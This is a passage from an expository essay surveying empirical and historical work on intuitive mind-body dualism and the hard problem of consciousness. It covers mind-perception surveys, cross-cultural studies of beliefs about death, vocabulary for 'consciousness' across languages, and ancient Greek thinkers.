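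Some evidence does link dualism to experience. *Love is in the soul, math is in the brain* reports that people attribute a mental phenomenon more to the soul and less to the brain when it involves a strong first-person experience. When they answer quickly, they lean further towards the soul for phenomena like falling in love, but not for ones like reading a map. This pattern could support a dualist explanation of the hard problem, but it could also reflect the way English speakers talk, since they often describe love, but not map-reading, as a matter of the soul. A theory of the hard problem also needs to explain why touch is puzzling as well as love.

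### Why a description of a brain may leave us cold

In *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2012) propose that we attribute consciousness in two ways. A fast, automatic process responds to cues such as eyes, distinctive movements and interactive behaviour. A slow process relies on deliberate reasoning and whatever we know about the thing. Their explanation doesn't depend on thoughts seeming less physical than sensations.

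In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (2011), the same three researchers and a colleague tested the fast process by asking people to judge as quickly as possible whether insects, plants, artefacts and other things had various mental states. As they predicted, people attributed conscious states only to the kinds of things that typically have such cues.

When we see a man wince, both processes lead us to conclude that he is in pain. A description of neurons firing in his brain doesn't activate the fast process, because it lacks cues such as eyes, movement and responses to us. We may still work out that this activity is his pain, but, as Peng explains in a master's thesis, we have to do so by reasoning, without intuitive confirmation. The conclusion then feels incomplete, and we take this feeling as a sign that the description has left something out. Adleberg, in *The Thought Experiments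 Are Rigged*, argues that understanding something as a mechanism makes us less likely to see it as an agent. If so, a more detailed account of the brain could make the gap seem wider.

This explains why a brain scan might not prompt us to attribute consciousness, but it has trouble explaining why pain seems different from belief. As Sytsma reads the theory, the cues incline us to attribute many kinds of mental state, whether or not they are phenomenally conscious. A diagram of neurons should therefore seem to leave out a person's beliefs as much as their pain. The theory also concerns how we recognise consciousness in other things, but someone with a toothache knows that it hurts without seeing a face, and can still wonder how neurons could produce the pain.

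The theory could be combined with Gottlieb and Lombrozo's finding about privacy. Even if we see no mind in a description of neurons, we may think we could eventually infer a person's beliefs from what they do. But we may think an outsider could only guess what the person's pain is like. Researchers could test the role of the fast process by giving people the same account of pain in the brain and showing only some of them a video of the patient's face. If Fiala and colleagues are right, people who see the face should find the account more complete.

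### Does explaining an intuition discredit it?

Berent argued in 2024 that consciousness seems non-physical in the zombie case and physical in the Mary case, so our intuitions cannot reflect what consciousness really is. But Chalmers could have both reactions without contradicting himself. Berent did not ask the participants in these experiments about zombies, and most of Fischer and Sytsma's participants did not think that a "duplicate" would lack consciousness. Ordinary people may therefore change their minds less between the two cases than she supposes.

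She also argues that we can't trust these intuitions because psychological biases produce them. But an intuition can have a psychological cause and still be reliable. Babies expect solid objects not to pass through each other, probably because of how their minds work, and they are right. A better test is whether we would have the intuition even if it were false. The idea that thoughts are less likely than sensations to show up in the brain fails this test, because many people hold it even though neuroscientists have found that both involve the brain.

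Nobody can check the hard problem against a brain scan in the same way. But if psychologists found a mechanism that would make any creature like us see a gap, whether or not its experiences were physical, then seeing the gap would be no evidence against physicalism. Berent accepts that her experiments cannot settle what consciousness is, and claims only that a psychological explanation weakens the argument from intuition. Such an explanation would not answer Chalmers's separate argument that physical explanations explain only functions, although people might find that argument less convincing if they stopped trusting the intuition behind it.

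The same reasoning applies to physicalists. If Berent is right that weaker mind-reading makes people see the mind as part of the body, then some physicalist intuitions also have a psychological cause, and that cause has no more to do with whether physicalism is true than the cause of dualist intuitions has to do with whether dualism is true.

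## Do people in different societies divide mind from body in the same way?

Most of the evidence for intuitive dualism described so far comes from Western countries. If intuitive dualism is innate, people on a small Fijian island or in a village in Madagascar should have it too. Researchers have compared many societies, and in all of them people distinguish thinking and remembering from bodily sensations such as hunger. But this distinction is much weaker than dualism. When researchers ask what a dead person can still do, the most common pattern of answers in most countries is that both mind and body have stopped working.

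### How researchers recover a concept from ratings

To learn how people divide up the mind, researchers ask many simple questions, such as whether a beetle gets hungry or a phone remembers things, and look for answers that go together. Asking directly would be hard, since many people have never thought about it and their language may have no matching words. Suppose someone gives the following ratings, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). The numbers are invented.

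| | Gets hungry | Feels pain | Remembers | Works things out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beetle | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Phone | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Child | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The ratings for hunger and pain are almost perfectly correlated (0.99), and so are those for remembering and working things out. But the ratings for hunger and remembering are only weakly correlated (0.19). Factor analysis is a statistical technique that finds such groups among dozens of questions by looking for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for most of the correlations. Two factors would be enough here, and a researcher might name them "body" and "mind".

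A physicalist could give these ratings, because phones store information but don't get hungry. Factor analysis shows which abilities people think occur together, but not whether they think a mind could exist without a body. The result also depends on which things the researchers ask people to rate. Without the phone, the correlation between hunger and memory in this example rises to 0.76, and the two groups of abilities are much harder to tell apart.

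### Two dimensions or three?

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters and 18 mental capacities. Each survey dealt with one capacity, and participants compared all 78 pairs of characters on that capacity. The researchers found two dimensions, which they called "experience" (including hunger and joy) and "agency" (including planning and self-control).

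The characters included a frog, a baby, a robot and God. According to Bower, in *Two dimensions of mind perception*, participants thought God had a lot of agency but little experience. They most wanted to avoid harming characters with a lot of experience, such as a young girl, and thought characters with a lot of agency deserved punishment for doing wrong.

The experience dimension looks rather like philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. But in four studies, Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman found three dimensions rather than two (summary reposted on Bownds's blog, 2017). They called them body, heart and mind, and each included some aspects of experience and some of agency. For example, people tend to group seeing colours with remembering rather than with pain.

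This suggests that people do not sort mental states by whether they are experiences. But as with the robot that sees red, someone with a general concept of experience may still think a thing has one kind of experience and lacks another.

### What varies between societies

In 2021 Weisman and a team of psychologists and anthropologists published a comparison of 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation. The researchers asked participants whether beings and objects such as a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle and a ghost could get hungry, remember things or feel love.

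In all five places, both adults and children separated thought and memory from sensations like hunger and pain, but people classed emotions differently from place to place. In the United States, China and Thailand, social and emotional abilities formed a third group, while in Ghana and Vanuatu they were spread across the other two. According to UMass Amherst, where one of the researchers works, children were most like the adults around them in how they separated mind from body, and least like them in how they understood emotions. The team concluded that children may be predisposed to distinguish thinking from bodily experience, but have to learn from their society how to understand the rest.

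That conclusion is plausible, but six-year-olds have had years to learn from adults. The distinction may also be easy to learn in any society, since people can see that food relieves hunger but not forgetfulness.

Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, compared 388 North Americans with 291 Fijians of indigenous or Indian descent. The North Americans' ratings of human minds formed roughly the same two dimensions that Gray and her colleagues had found, while the Fijians' ratings formed three. Pain, fear, anger and hunger still went together, but agency split into one dimension concerning other people, such as understanding their feelings and knowing right from wrong, and another concerning thinking and planning.

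Even the North Americans' grouping did not quite match the philosophers' category. Their ratings of joy were slightly more closely related to their ratings of thinking and self-control than to those of hunger and pain, even though joy is a feeling.

Many indigenous Fijians also hold that nobody can truly know what is in another person's mind, a view that anthropologists call "opacity of mind". This view is mainly about other people's intentions and motives, although it sounds like the knowledge intuition that we can never know what it is like to be a bat. Opacity of mind may also have more to do with politeness than with beliefs about the nature of minds. Willard and McNamara suggest that indigenous Fijians may consider it intrusive to talk about other people's thoughts, but still consider those thoughts when making sense of people's actions.

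### Can people imagine leaving the body?

Many anthropologists regard mind–body dualism as a Western idea that owes a lot to Descartes. They point to peoples such as the Cashinahua of the Amazon, who think of some knowledge as attached to the skin. *Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Person-Body Reasoning* (Cohen, Burdett and colleagues, 2011) tested this view in Oxford and on Marajó Island, at the mouth of the Amazon in Brazil. Most of the Brazilian participants had no more than three years of schooling, and some had none.

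One group in each place imagined leaving their body and judged whether they could still see, know things, feel happy and so on. Other groups imagined leaving their body and entering a rock or a plant. If leaving the body made sense only to people with a Cartesian heritage, the Brazilians should have answered at random or very differently from the British.

People in both places largely agreed about which abilities depend on the body. They differed more over what an ability would need to continue, such as whether any physical object would be enough or only a living one. But the task asked people to suppose that they had left their body, so it couldn't show whether they thought this was possible. People who don't believe in ghosts can still agree that a ghost would have memories but wouldn't need to eat. Cohen and colleagues say they did not set out to establish whether dualism is the default.

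In *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism*, Chudek, McNamara and colleagues (2013) showed a cartoon that needed very little language to 180 Canadian children, and to 42 children and 38 adults on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where villagers had little experience of films or television. Its main character is Penny, a pentagon who likes cake. In the last scene, a wall with a narrow gap blocks her way. She tries to squeeze through, gives up and stops moving. A small triangle, motionless until then, starts moving and goes through the gap to the cake. The experimenters then asked participants to point to Penny.

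Anyone who pointed to the triangle seemed to think that Penny had switched bodies. About 10% did so when the pentagon had moved away from the triangle before stopping. That rose to about 70% when the pentagon had moved towards the triangle and its eyes had vanished and reappeared on the triangle. Moving a bow tie instead of the eyes had no such effect. In an earlier scene that gave no hint of a switch, 4.4% pointed to the wrong shape.

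Overall, Fijians pointed to the triangle more often than Canadians did, and Canadians did not point to it more often as they grew older. Both findings count against the idea that people gradually absorb dualism from Western culture. Among the Fijians, each extra year of formal schooling was associated with 20% lower odds of pointing to the triangle.

This is good evidence against the view that dualism is a Western invention, but weaker evidence that it is innate. Many indigenous Fijians believe in ancestor spirits, so villagers on Yasawa could have learned from their own culture that minds can move between bodies. Participants may also have been following the conventions of stories. A child can understand that the frog in a fairy tale is really the prince without having a view on whether real minds can change bodies.

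### What can the dead still do?

Dualist ideas are easy to find among the Vezo of Madagascar, with whom the anthropologist Rita Astuti has lived. Vezo adults say that a person's spirit leaves the body at death and visits relatives in dreams, sometimes to complain of cold or hunger. Astuti's adoptive father told her that he would let her know of his death by visiting her in a dream, even if she was in London.

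But in *What happens after death?* (2007), Astuti also describes helping to carry a dead woman across a river. When Astuti worried that the woman's blanket had got wet, a villager told her, with both disbelief and sympathy, that the woman could no longer feel hot or cold.

To find out which idea guides people's judgments, Astuti told 23 adults about a man who dies of a fever in hospital. She asked whether seven parts or processes of his body still worked, and whether he kept seven mental abilities, such as hearing, feeling hungry and knowing his wife's name. Another 23 adults answered the same questions about a man whose family had honoured him at his tomb.

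| | Hospital story | Tomb story |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily functions that stop (average out of 7) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Mental functions that stop (average out of 7) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| People who said that all seven mental functions stop | 43% | 13% |

People who heard either story were more likely to say that mental functions continue after death than that bodily ones do, as intuitive dualism predicts. But they also said that most mental functions stop. People whose story reminded them of the rituals for the dead were less likely to say that every mental function had stopped, but different people heard each story, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

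Vezo children learn about death in the opposite order to what intuitive dualism suggests. In *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors in rural Madagascar* (2008), Astuti and Paul Harris found that five-year-olds gave no consistent answers about what stops at death, while seven-year-olds consistently said that both body and mind stop. Adults were more likely than older children to say that the dead still know and remember things. Bering had taken the reverse age difference as evidence against learning. The Vezo pattern is what we would expect if people learn about the afterlife from others.

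### Is dualism the default?

The Vezo answers resemble those that Barrett and colleagues collected in six populations. Earlier researchers often treated the difference between mental and bodily states as a sign of dualism, but this difference can appear even if people hardly ever give a dualist answer.

Barrett and colleagues propose that physicalist answers are so common because our ordinary ways of thinking about minds and death lead us to judge that mental states end when the body dies. Even young children know that a dead animal can no longer act, and we usually think about what someone wants or believes to make sense of what they do. On this view, people can think in dualist terms but don't do so by default.

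The largest such study supports much of this. In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?* (2023), Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues told 10,195 people in 24 countries about Bill, whose grandmother had just died, and asked them six yes-or-no questions about her. The table gives the percentages who said yes in all 24 countries together and in five of them.

| | Still hungry | Brain works | Hears Bill | Knows his favourite food | Wants to talk to him | Loves him |
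|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 countries | 5 | 11 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 59 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 4 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 31 |
| Turkey | 2 | 7 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 43 | 50 | 52 | 69 |
| China | 11 | 27 | 34 | 50 | 63 | 82 |
| India | 28 | 42 | 52 | 65 | 59 | 73 |

In 19 of the 24 countries, the most common pattern was to answer no to all six questions. But 61% of participants said yes at least once, so the results don't show that nearly everyone is a physicalist about death. Participants were more likely to say yes if a priest or another religious figure told Bill she was with God than if a doctor told him she was dead.

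A yes is not always a dualist answer. In India, more than two in five participants said that the dead grandmother's brain still worked. Someone who thinks that she can hear because her brain still works has not separated her mind from her body. Participants also chose between pictures of two circles, which stood for mind and body and overlapped to varying degrees. Those who chose circles further apart did not make a bigger distinction between the grandmother's mental and bodily states. This distinction, which researchers have used to detect dualism, may therefore measure something else.

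A defender of intuitive dualism could reply that people overrule their first reaction when they fill in a questionnaire. Bering found in 2002 that over half of the people who denied an afterlife still said that some emotions and knowledge continue after death. But about a quarter of Hoogeveen's participants completely rejected life after death, and only 23% of that group said that anything continued, so few of them showed signs of a hidden dualist intuition.

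Given these findings, researchers can no longer cite beliefs about death as evidence that people everywhere are dualists by default. This removes one of the main arguments for Bloom's claim that people think of mind and body as separate, but it doesn't refute the claim, since a dualist can believe that the soul dies with the body.

### Do people everywhere recognise feelings?

Ideas about feelings seem more alike across societies than ideas about death. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues interviewed 1,025 children and teenagers and 190 adults in 33 communities for *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (2026). They asked whether animals have thoughts or feelings, and whether these are like human ones.

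From the answers, they estimated a 97% probability that a typical child of about eleven would say animals have feelings, and an 88% probability that the child would say animals have thoughts. Such a child would most likely say that animals' feelings are like ours (65%) but that their thoughts are different (78%). But children in a rural Hai//om community in Namibia were more likely to deny than to accept that animals have thoughts or feelings.

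Most of these children thought that animals feel much as we do, whereas philosophers often use a bat to show how alien another creature's experience might be. The children may have meant only that a dog can be frightened or sad too, which could be true even if we can never know what its fear is like. Still, they saw a bigger difference between humans and animals in thinking than in feeling. We would expect the opposite if experience struck people everywhere as the most mysterious part of the mind.

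In *How Does the Mind Grow?* (2026), Meng and colleagues asked adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States when various abilities first appear in a person's life. In every country, the abilities fell into two groups. People thought that seeing, fear, hunger and pain appear earlier than reasoning, beliefs, self-restraint and pride.

Here people group seeing with pain, as philosophers would expect, whereas in Weisman's work they group it with memory. People evidently group mental states differently depending on whether they are thinking about which things have those states or about when the states develop. Neither grouping matches phenomenal consciousness exactly, since people also feel pride.

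*The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) reports a survey of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, people's views of how much a being matters morally were most strongly related to whether they thought it could feel pleasure and pain. So people in very different societies have an idea of feeling and treat it as morally important.

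The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann (2021), in *Mind*, observes that all ethnographies describe people who think, feel, imagine, hope and are aware, although societies differ over what thoughts can do and where the mind ends and the world begins. Such people have the concepts of particular experiences that Chalmers thinks problem intuitions need. But someone can know and care that a goat feels pain without ever wondering how its brain produces the pain. None of these researchers asked about that, and even Sytsma and Ozdemir, in their cross-cultural robot study, asked who has experiences, not whether anyone could explain them.

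### Translation, sampling and schooling

Translation affects nearly all of these studies, because many languages have no exact equivalent of the English "mind". Astuti notes that the Vezo distinguish what belongs to the body from what belongs to the mind or spirit, which only roughly matches the English distinction between bodily and mental. She therefore asked about particular abilities, such as remembering where one's house is, and inferred the distinction from people's answers. Neldner and colleagues let local collaborators choose the most suitable words for "thoughts" and "feelings". But the English word "feelings" already covers sensations, intuitions and emotions, and translators put the interviews from the Republic of the Congo into French first, then into English or German.

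Participants can find the form of a question unfamiliar, as well as its words. Willard and McNamara found weaker correlations among Fijians' ratings than among North Americans', perhaps because the Fijians had rarely used rating scales. Vezo elders tended to suspect that anyone who asked whether a dead man's legs still move was wasting their time, so Astuti relied on their trust in her and did not risk interviewing the same people twice.

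Larger surveys avoid some of these difficulties by recruiting people online or at universities, but their samples may not be typical of each country. In Hoogeveen's survey, the Dutch participants were 58 years old on average and three-quarters were men, while the Romanians were 24 on average and 85% were women. Some of the difference between the two countries could be due to age or sex rather than culture. The survey on moral standing recruited everyone through one website, Toloka, so it probably missed people like the villagers of Yasawa and Marajó.

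Chudek and colleagues suggest that Western education may make people less dualist by teaching them how much the mind depends on the brain. If so, surveys of educated adults underestimate how naturally dualism comes to people. But lessons about the brain can hardly be the main reason why Vezo seven-year-olds say that death ends everything. These children have seen dead animals and have not yet learned most of what adults believe about the ancestors.

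## Do all languages have a word for consciousness?

Few languages have a word that matches the English "consciousness" exactly, and English speakers have used it in its present sense for only about three centuries. Some philosophers take this as a sign that philosophers invented the idea of phenomenal consciousness. But people can have an idea without a word for it, and they can wonder why a burn hurts without a general idea of experience.

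### What Greek, Chinese and Croatian lack

In a 1988 essay, translated into Slovene as *“—”, yishi, duh, um in zavest*, the philosopher Kathy Wilkes looks for equivalents of "mind" and "consciousness" in ancient Greek, Chinese and Croatian. Her title lists the nearest words she found, with a dash for Greek because she found no equivalent. The Greek *psychē* comes closest to "mind", but everything alive has a *psychē*, including grass. Aristotle still wrote at length about dreams, pain, emotion and the five senses. Wilkes challenges anyone who thinks he overlooked consciousness to say what he left out.

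She doesn't think that a missing word proves anything by itself. Every language lacks some words that others have, and nobody had a word for electrons until physicists needed one. She is arguing against the claim that consciousness is obvious. Philosophers who make this claim think consciousness is more like a tiger than an electron, because anyone can see that it exists and only explaining it is hard. If they are right, it is strange that whole civilisations never named it.

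It may not be so strange for a language to lack a word for consciousness, because people mostly need words for the differences they want to talk about. Someone with a toothache needs a word for pain, but rarely needs one for whatever a toothache has in common with seeing a tomato.

Where a language does have a similar word, it often has a different meaning. The table includes some examples from the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's *Two levels of verbal communication, universal and culture-specific* (2016).

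| Word | Nearest English word | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese *yìshí* | consciousness | Everything mental as opposed to matter; or the highest level of mental development; or awareness of something |
| French *conscience* | consciousness | Both consciousness and moral conscience |
| Croatian *um* | mind | Reason and understanding, but not unruly thoughts and feelings |
| Danish *sind* | mind | A person's mentality, identity and deeper feelings; a *sind* can "boil" but can't be brilliant |
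| Trinidadian Creole *mine* | mind | The unseen part that makes someone a good person; a "good mine" is not a clever one |

French uses *conscience* for both consciousness and conscience, and speakers rely on context to show which they mean. German has separate words, *Bewusstsein* for consciousness and *Gewissen* for conscience. Wilkes accepts that both languages have true equivalents of the English word "consciousness".

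The Chinese word, *yìshí*, is more of a problem. According to the philosopher Qiu Renzong, whom she consulted, both parts of the word originally had to do with knowing and remembering. In its broadest modern use, it even covers personality. As a psychological term, it means something that depends on language and that only humans are supposed to have, which would exclude a dog's pain or a baby's hunger.

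In a Chinese-language survey about the hard problem, it would be safer to ask about pain than about *yìshí*. A participant asked whether the brain explains *yìshí* might think of all of mental life, or of abilities that depend on language, which Chalmers would count among the easy problems.

### Does "consciousness" pick out one thing?

Wilkes has a further argument that doesn't depend on translation. Scientists look for natural kinds, which are groups whose members obey shared laws. Gold is a natural kind and briefcases are not. She thinks "conscious" lumps together at least four things: being awake, bodily sensations such as itches, perception through the senses, and thoughts such as "I must buy toothpaste". She doubts that any important law covers all four, and finds many cases where nobody knows whether to use the word. At one conference, psychologists split about evenly over whether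 someone who drives perfectly while deep in conversation is conscious of driving.

Wilkes concludes that psychologists should drop the term and study the four groups separately. This may be good advice, but following it wouldn't get rid of the hard problem. A psychologist who studied only bodily sensations could still ask why an itch feels like anything. If Wilkes is right, we should perhaps expect several explanations instead of one.

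### Words that every language has

Wierzbicka agrees that "mind" is a product of English-speaking culture. In *Experience, evidence, and sense* (2010), she argues that "experience" is too, and traces its modern meanings to British empiricism, the philosophical tradition that bases knowledge on the senses. But she also thinks some words have equivalents in every language. She and her colleagues have identified 65 of these, which they call semantic primes, including "think", "know", "want", "feel" and "see".

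To qualify as a prime, a meaning must be too simple to define in other words, and all or nearly all languages must have some way to express it. Linguists who use the method then explain more complicated words in terms of primes, so that speakers of any language could in principle understand the explanation. For example, Wierzbicka explains someone's "mind" roughly as follows:

- It is a part of this someone, but not a part of this someone's body.
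- People can't see it.
- Something happens in it when this someone thinks.
- Because of it, this someone can think and know many things.

This definition doesn't mention feeling. If it is correct, people who say that the mind is separate from the body may be thinking of their thoughts rather than their aches, so their answers provide little evidence about the hard problem. But the definition probably shouldn't rule out the mind being part of the body. Many people in the surveys agreed with statements like "the mind is the brain", which would be a contradiction under this definition, like "a bachelor is a married man".

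Wierzbicka also says that all cultures appear to agree that a person has a body, which people can see, and another part, which they can't. But cultures disagree about what the other part does, and in Trinidad it has more to do with being good than with having experiences. Invisible things can also be physical, like the wind, so this agreement isn't clear evidence that dualism is universal.

Other linguists have criticised the method. Some who work with less-studied languages say those languages lack certain primes. Nicholas Evans, for example, argued that the Australian language Dalabon has no words for two of them. Wierzbicka and her colleagues have replied to such claims in detail. She says the list grew from 14 primes in 1972 to 65 mainly because of criticism from within their own group. Ray Jackendoff, by contrast, thinks a concept can be universal even if most languages have no word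 for it, and gives rights as an example.

The method also allows a fixed phrase or part of a word to express a prime. This makes primes easier to find, but it weakens the case that English has no ordinary expression for phenomenal consciousness. If phrases count, "what it's like" is a candidate, although its everyday meaning is broader than the one philosophers give it.

### How people use the word "experience"

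Many philosophers think that "experience" is the ordinary English word for phenomenal consciousness. In *‘Experience’, ordinary and philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer (2023) tested this by looking at how people use the word. They took random samples from ten leading philosophy journals and from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains about a billion words from sources such as magazines, websites and subtitles. The samples contained about 100 uses each of "experience" and "experiences" from non-academic texts, academic texts and philosophy articles. They classified the uses independently and agreed on the main category for 93% of them.

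The table shows how often the words were nouns referring to a mental state or episode.

| Sample | "experience" | "experiences" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic texts | 3% | 2% |
| Academic texts | 13% | 5% |
| Philosophy journals | 35% | 75% |
| – articles on philosophy of mind | 66% | 86% |
| – other philosophy articles | 24% | 67% |

In non-academic texts, 44% of uses of "experience" meant knowledge or skill and how someone gained it, as in getting some work experience, and 41% meant an event that someone took part in. "Experiences" nearly always meant events (94%). Even the five non-academic uses that referred to mental states came from contexts such as an interview with a professor or a discussion of a philosopher's work.

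Sytsma and Fischer say that the mental sense clearly dominates only in the philosophy of mind. This is true of the singular, but philosophers in other fields also use the plural mostly for mental states.

Their results for ordinary English depend partly on where they drew the line between events and mental states. They counted the way an event strikes or affects someone under "events", and 11 of the 98 non-academic uses of "experience" were of this kind. But how a funeral strikes someone is at least close to what it is like for them to be there. The verb emphasised mental states more often than the noun did, in three of its 12 non-academic uses, including one about people who "experience" paranoia. So the study shows that English speakers rarely use the noun as philosophers of mind do, but not that they never use "experience" to talk about how things feel.

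The researchers also looked for a better candidate by using a computer model, trained on two online encyclopedias of philosophy, to find the words that philosophers use most like "experience". The familiar nouns it found were "perception", "awareness" and "sensation". In everyday English, "perception" and "awareness" have more to do with noticing and knowing things, and people don't usually call seeing a tomato a sensation. Wierzbicka similarly claims that no known language has a word for both what we see and what we feel. Chalmers replies that "experience" is such a word, since we can experience both disappointment and a concert. Sytsma and Fischer answer that attending a concert involves much more than what we see and hear.

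They suspect that philosophers slip from the ordinary meaning to the technical one without noticing. David Lewis, for example, took the saying that experience is the best teacher to mean that we can learn what an experience is like only by having it. Most people who say this probably mean that practice is more useful than lessons.

### Can people have a concept without a word?

Sytsma and Fischer argue that if phenomenal consciousness were as obvious as philosophers say, people would have a concept of it and their language would have a word for it. They accept that people might have the concept without a word, or that English might be unusual, but they think philosophers now have to produce other evidence. They say their results alone don't justify doubting that phenomenal consciousness exists.

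People often have concepts they have no word for. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, which Germans call *übermorgen*, but English speakers have no trouble making plans for it. Similarly, the word "unconscious" first appeared in English in 1751, but Wilkes says that earlier writers took it for granted that much of the mind lies beyond our awareness. They didn't need a word for this because nobody had yet denied it.

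If she is right about the unconscious, the same could be true of consciousness. However, her example works because earlier writers described the unconscious without having a single word for it. Anyone who says that people have an unnamed concept of phenomenal consciousness should be able to point to similar descriptions, such as a remark that groups pain with seeing red because both feel like something.

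The psychologist Julian Jaynes drew a much bolder conclusion from vocabulary. His *In A Manner of Speaking* (1978) says that early Greek and Hebrew texts contain no mental words, and that words for knowing, remembering and imagining appeared only over the following centuries. He suggested that the Greeks of the Mycenaean age, more than 3,000 years ago, were not conscious. Sleutels argues in *Greek Zombies* that critics have dismissed this suggestion too quickly.

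If Jaynes is right about the texts, early Greek and Hebrew are exceptions to Wierzbicka's claim that every language has a word for "know". But even a complete lack of mental words wouldn't show that people had no experiences, since babies feel pain long before they can say so.

### Can people be puzzled without the concept?

If Chalmers is right that concepts of particular experiences are enough for problem intuitions, a language may need only ordinary words such as "pain" and "red" to express them. Someone without a word for weather can still wonder why it rains, and someone who can talk about pain and the brain can wonder why damage to a tooth hurts. Words for red and green are enough to describe colour inversion.

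Semantic primes alone may be enough to state the hard problem. In *From ‘Consciousness’ to ‘I Think, I Feel, I Know’* (2019), a reply to Chalmers, Wierzbicka recommends that researchers replace "consciousness" and "experience" with words that speakers of any language can understand. Researchers can follow her advice and still describe the case that puzzles him: "Something happens in a part of this someone's body. Because of this, this someone feels something bad." Anyone who understands these sentences can ask why what happens in the body leads to the feeling, and whether knowing everything that happens in the body would answer that question.

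Without a general concept of consciousness, though, people could ask why a burn hurts or why lemons taste sour, but they couldn't say that all experiences pose the same problem. Philosophers may therefore have contributed the generalisation, even if the puzzlement didn't start with them.

Grammar could also make the problem seem worse than it is. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, ancient Greek thinkers often asked about nouns, such as "justice" or "beauty", while Chinese philosophers used words that work like verbs to discuss being. Wilkes similarly worries that the plural "visual experiences" makes seeing sound like a collection of objects inside the head. She would rather say that someone seems to see a tomato than that they have an experience of one. This removes the mysterious objects, but "Why does it hurt when these neurons fire?" contains no noun for an experience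 and is just as hard to answer.

Having a word for consciousness isn't enough to produce the puzzle either. English speakers have had one for centuries, yet many of the people Díaz surveyed saw no special problem about pain. Wilkes suggested finding out whether Croatian psychologists, whose word for consciousness has weaker ties to their words for mind, worry about consciousness as much as English-speaking psychologists do. She feared that the influence of English on science would spoil the comparison.

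Speakers of ancient Greek were not influenced by English, but researchers cannot survey them. Translators sometimes use "consciousness" for the Greek words *sunaisthēsis* and *suneidēsis*, which can make an ancient text seem to be about the hard problem when it isn't. *Problems with 'consciousness'* argues that vocabulary cannot settle whether ancient philosophers posed, or could have posed, the hard problem, and that historians have to examine the arguments in which the words appear.

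## Were ancient Greek, Indian and Chinese thinkers puzzled by mind and body?

Philosophers in ancient Greece, India and China debated whether the body can account for the mind. Most wanted to know whether anything survives death, or what in a person thinks and judges. Few asked why experience feels like anything. The nearest examples are a Roman poet's admission that ordinary kinds of matter can't produce sensation, some Indian arguments that awareness differs in kind from whatever it reveals, and a Chinese objection that people must have something wood lacks, since they are aware and wood is not.

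### A sore leg and an immortal soul

Plato's *Phaedo* takes place on the day of Socrates's execution. After the jailers remove his chains, Socrates rubs his leg and remarks how strange it is that pleasure follows pain so closely. He doesn't ask how a leg can hurt at all, though he spends much of the day arguing that his soul will outlive his body.

Socrates' friend Simmias suggests that the soul may be like the tuning of a lyre, which is invisible and beautiful but can't outlast the wood and strings. Socrates answers that the soul can oppose the body, as when a thirsty person decides not to drink, whereas a tuning could never oppose its own strings. This argument is about what controls a person, and a physicalist could reply that one part of the brain overrules another.

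Socrates finds a gap in physical explanation. His bones and sinews may explain how he can sit in prison, but not why he stays there, because they could also have carried him abroad. He stays because he thinks it right. This resembles an explanatory intuition, but it concerns reasons rather than experience, and Chalmers would count explaining a decision among the easy problems.

The soul in the *Phaedo* also thinks best when sights, sounds and pains don't distract it. Socrates therefore expects the soul to survive as a thinker, and he associates pain more with the body, as people in many modern studies do when they talk about the dead.

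A soul that leaves the body could still be physical, consisting of something like breath. In *On the Greek Origins of the Concepts Incorporeality and Immateriality*, Renehan criticises scholars who credited Greeks of the sixth century BCE with the idea of an immaterial soul. Those scholars assumed that whatever is independent of the body must be free from matter.

The Nation's *Self as Sovereign* reports the historian A. A. Long's suggestion that the distinction between soul and body became influential among the Greeks because of political rhetoric in the city-states of the fifth century BCE. Long finds the earliest surviving systematic version of the distinction in a speech by Gorgias, who argued that Helen of Troy was not to blame because persuasion had overpowered her. If Long is right, the cultural hypothesis explains at least why the distinction became prominent.

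### Why do round atoms taste sweet?

Democritus, a contemporary of Socrates, held that only atoms and empty space really exist, and that sweetness, heat and colour exist "by convention". According to Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus, Democritus attributed sweetness to round, fairly large atoms and sourness to small, angular ones.

In one surviving fragment, the senses complain that the mind takes its evidence from them and then overthrows them. This is a problem about knowledge, because someone who learned about atoms by looking and touching can't safely conclude that looking and touching are misleading. A modern reader will also want to know why round atoms should taste of anything if atoms themselves have no taste, but the fragments don't discuss this.

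The atomists' explanations may also have sounded complete. Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BCE who followed the Greek atomist Epicurus, wrote that honey has smooth particles, while bitter wormwood has hooked ones that tear their way into the senses. This sounds right because everyone knows that scratches hurt, but it doesn't explain why they hurt, which is the hard problem.

Lucretius saw a difficulty in explaining sensation. He first argued that a creature that feels can be made of atoms that don't, just as a person can laugh without being made of atoms that laugh. Later in the poem, he listed breath, heat and air as ingredients of the soul, but wrote that the mind cannot accept that any of these produces sensation. He therefore added a fourth, nameless ingredient, which he described as finer and quicker than anything else.

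This is a clear explanatory intuition. Lucretius had it without any metaphysical intuition, because the fourth ingredient is also made of atoms. Adding that ingredient does not solve the problem, since one can still ask why small, quick atoms should produce feeling when larger ones don't.

### What is smelling besides being changed?

Air can take on the smell of an onion without perceiving it, so in *On the Soul* Aristotle asks what smelling is "besides" undergoing a certain change. *Aristotle on Consciousness* (Caston 2002) argues that this wording makes sense only if the nose changes in a way that air can too. If so, Aristotle is asking what an animal has in addition to the change, which is close to asking what experience adds to a physical process.

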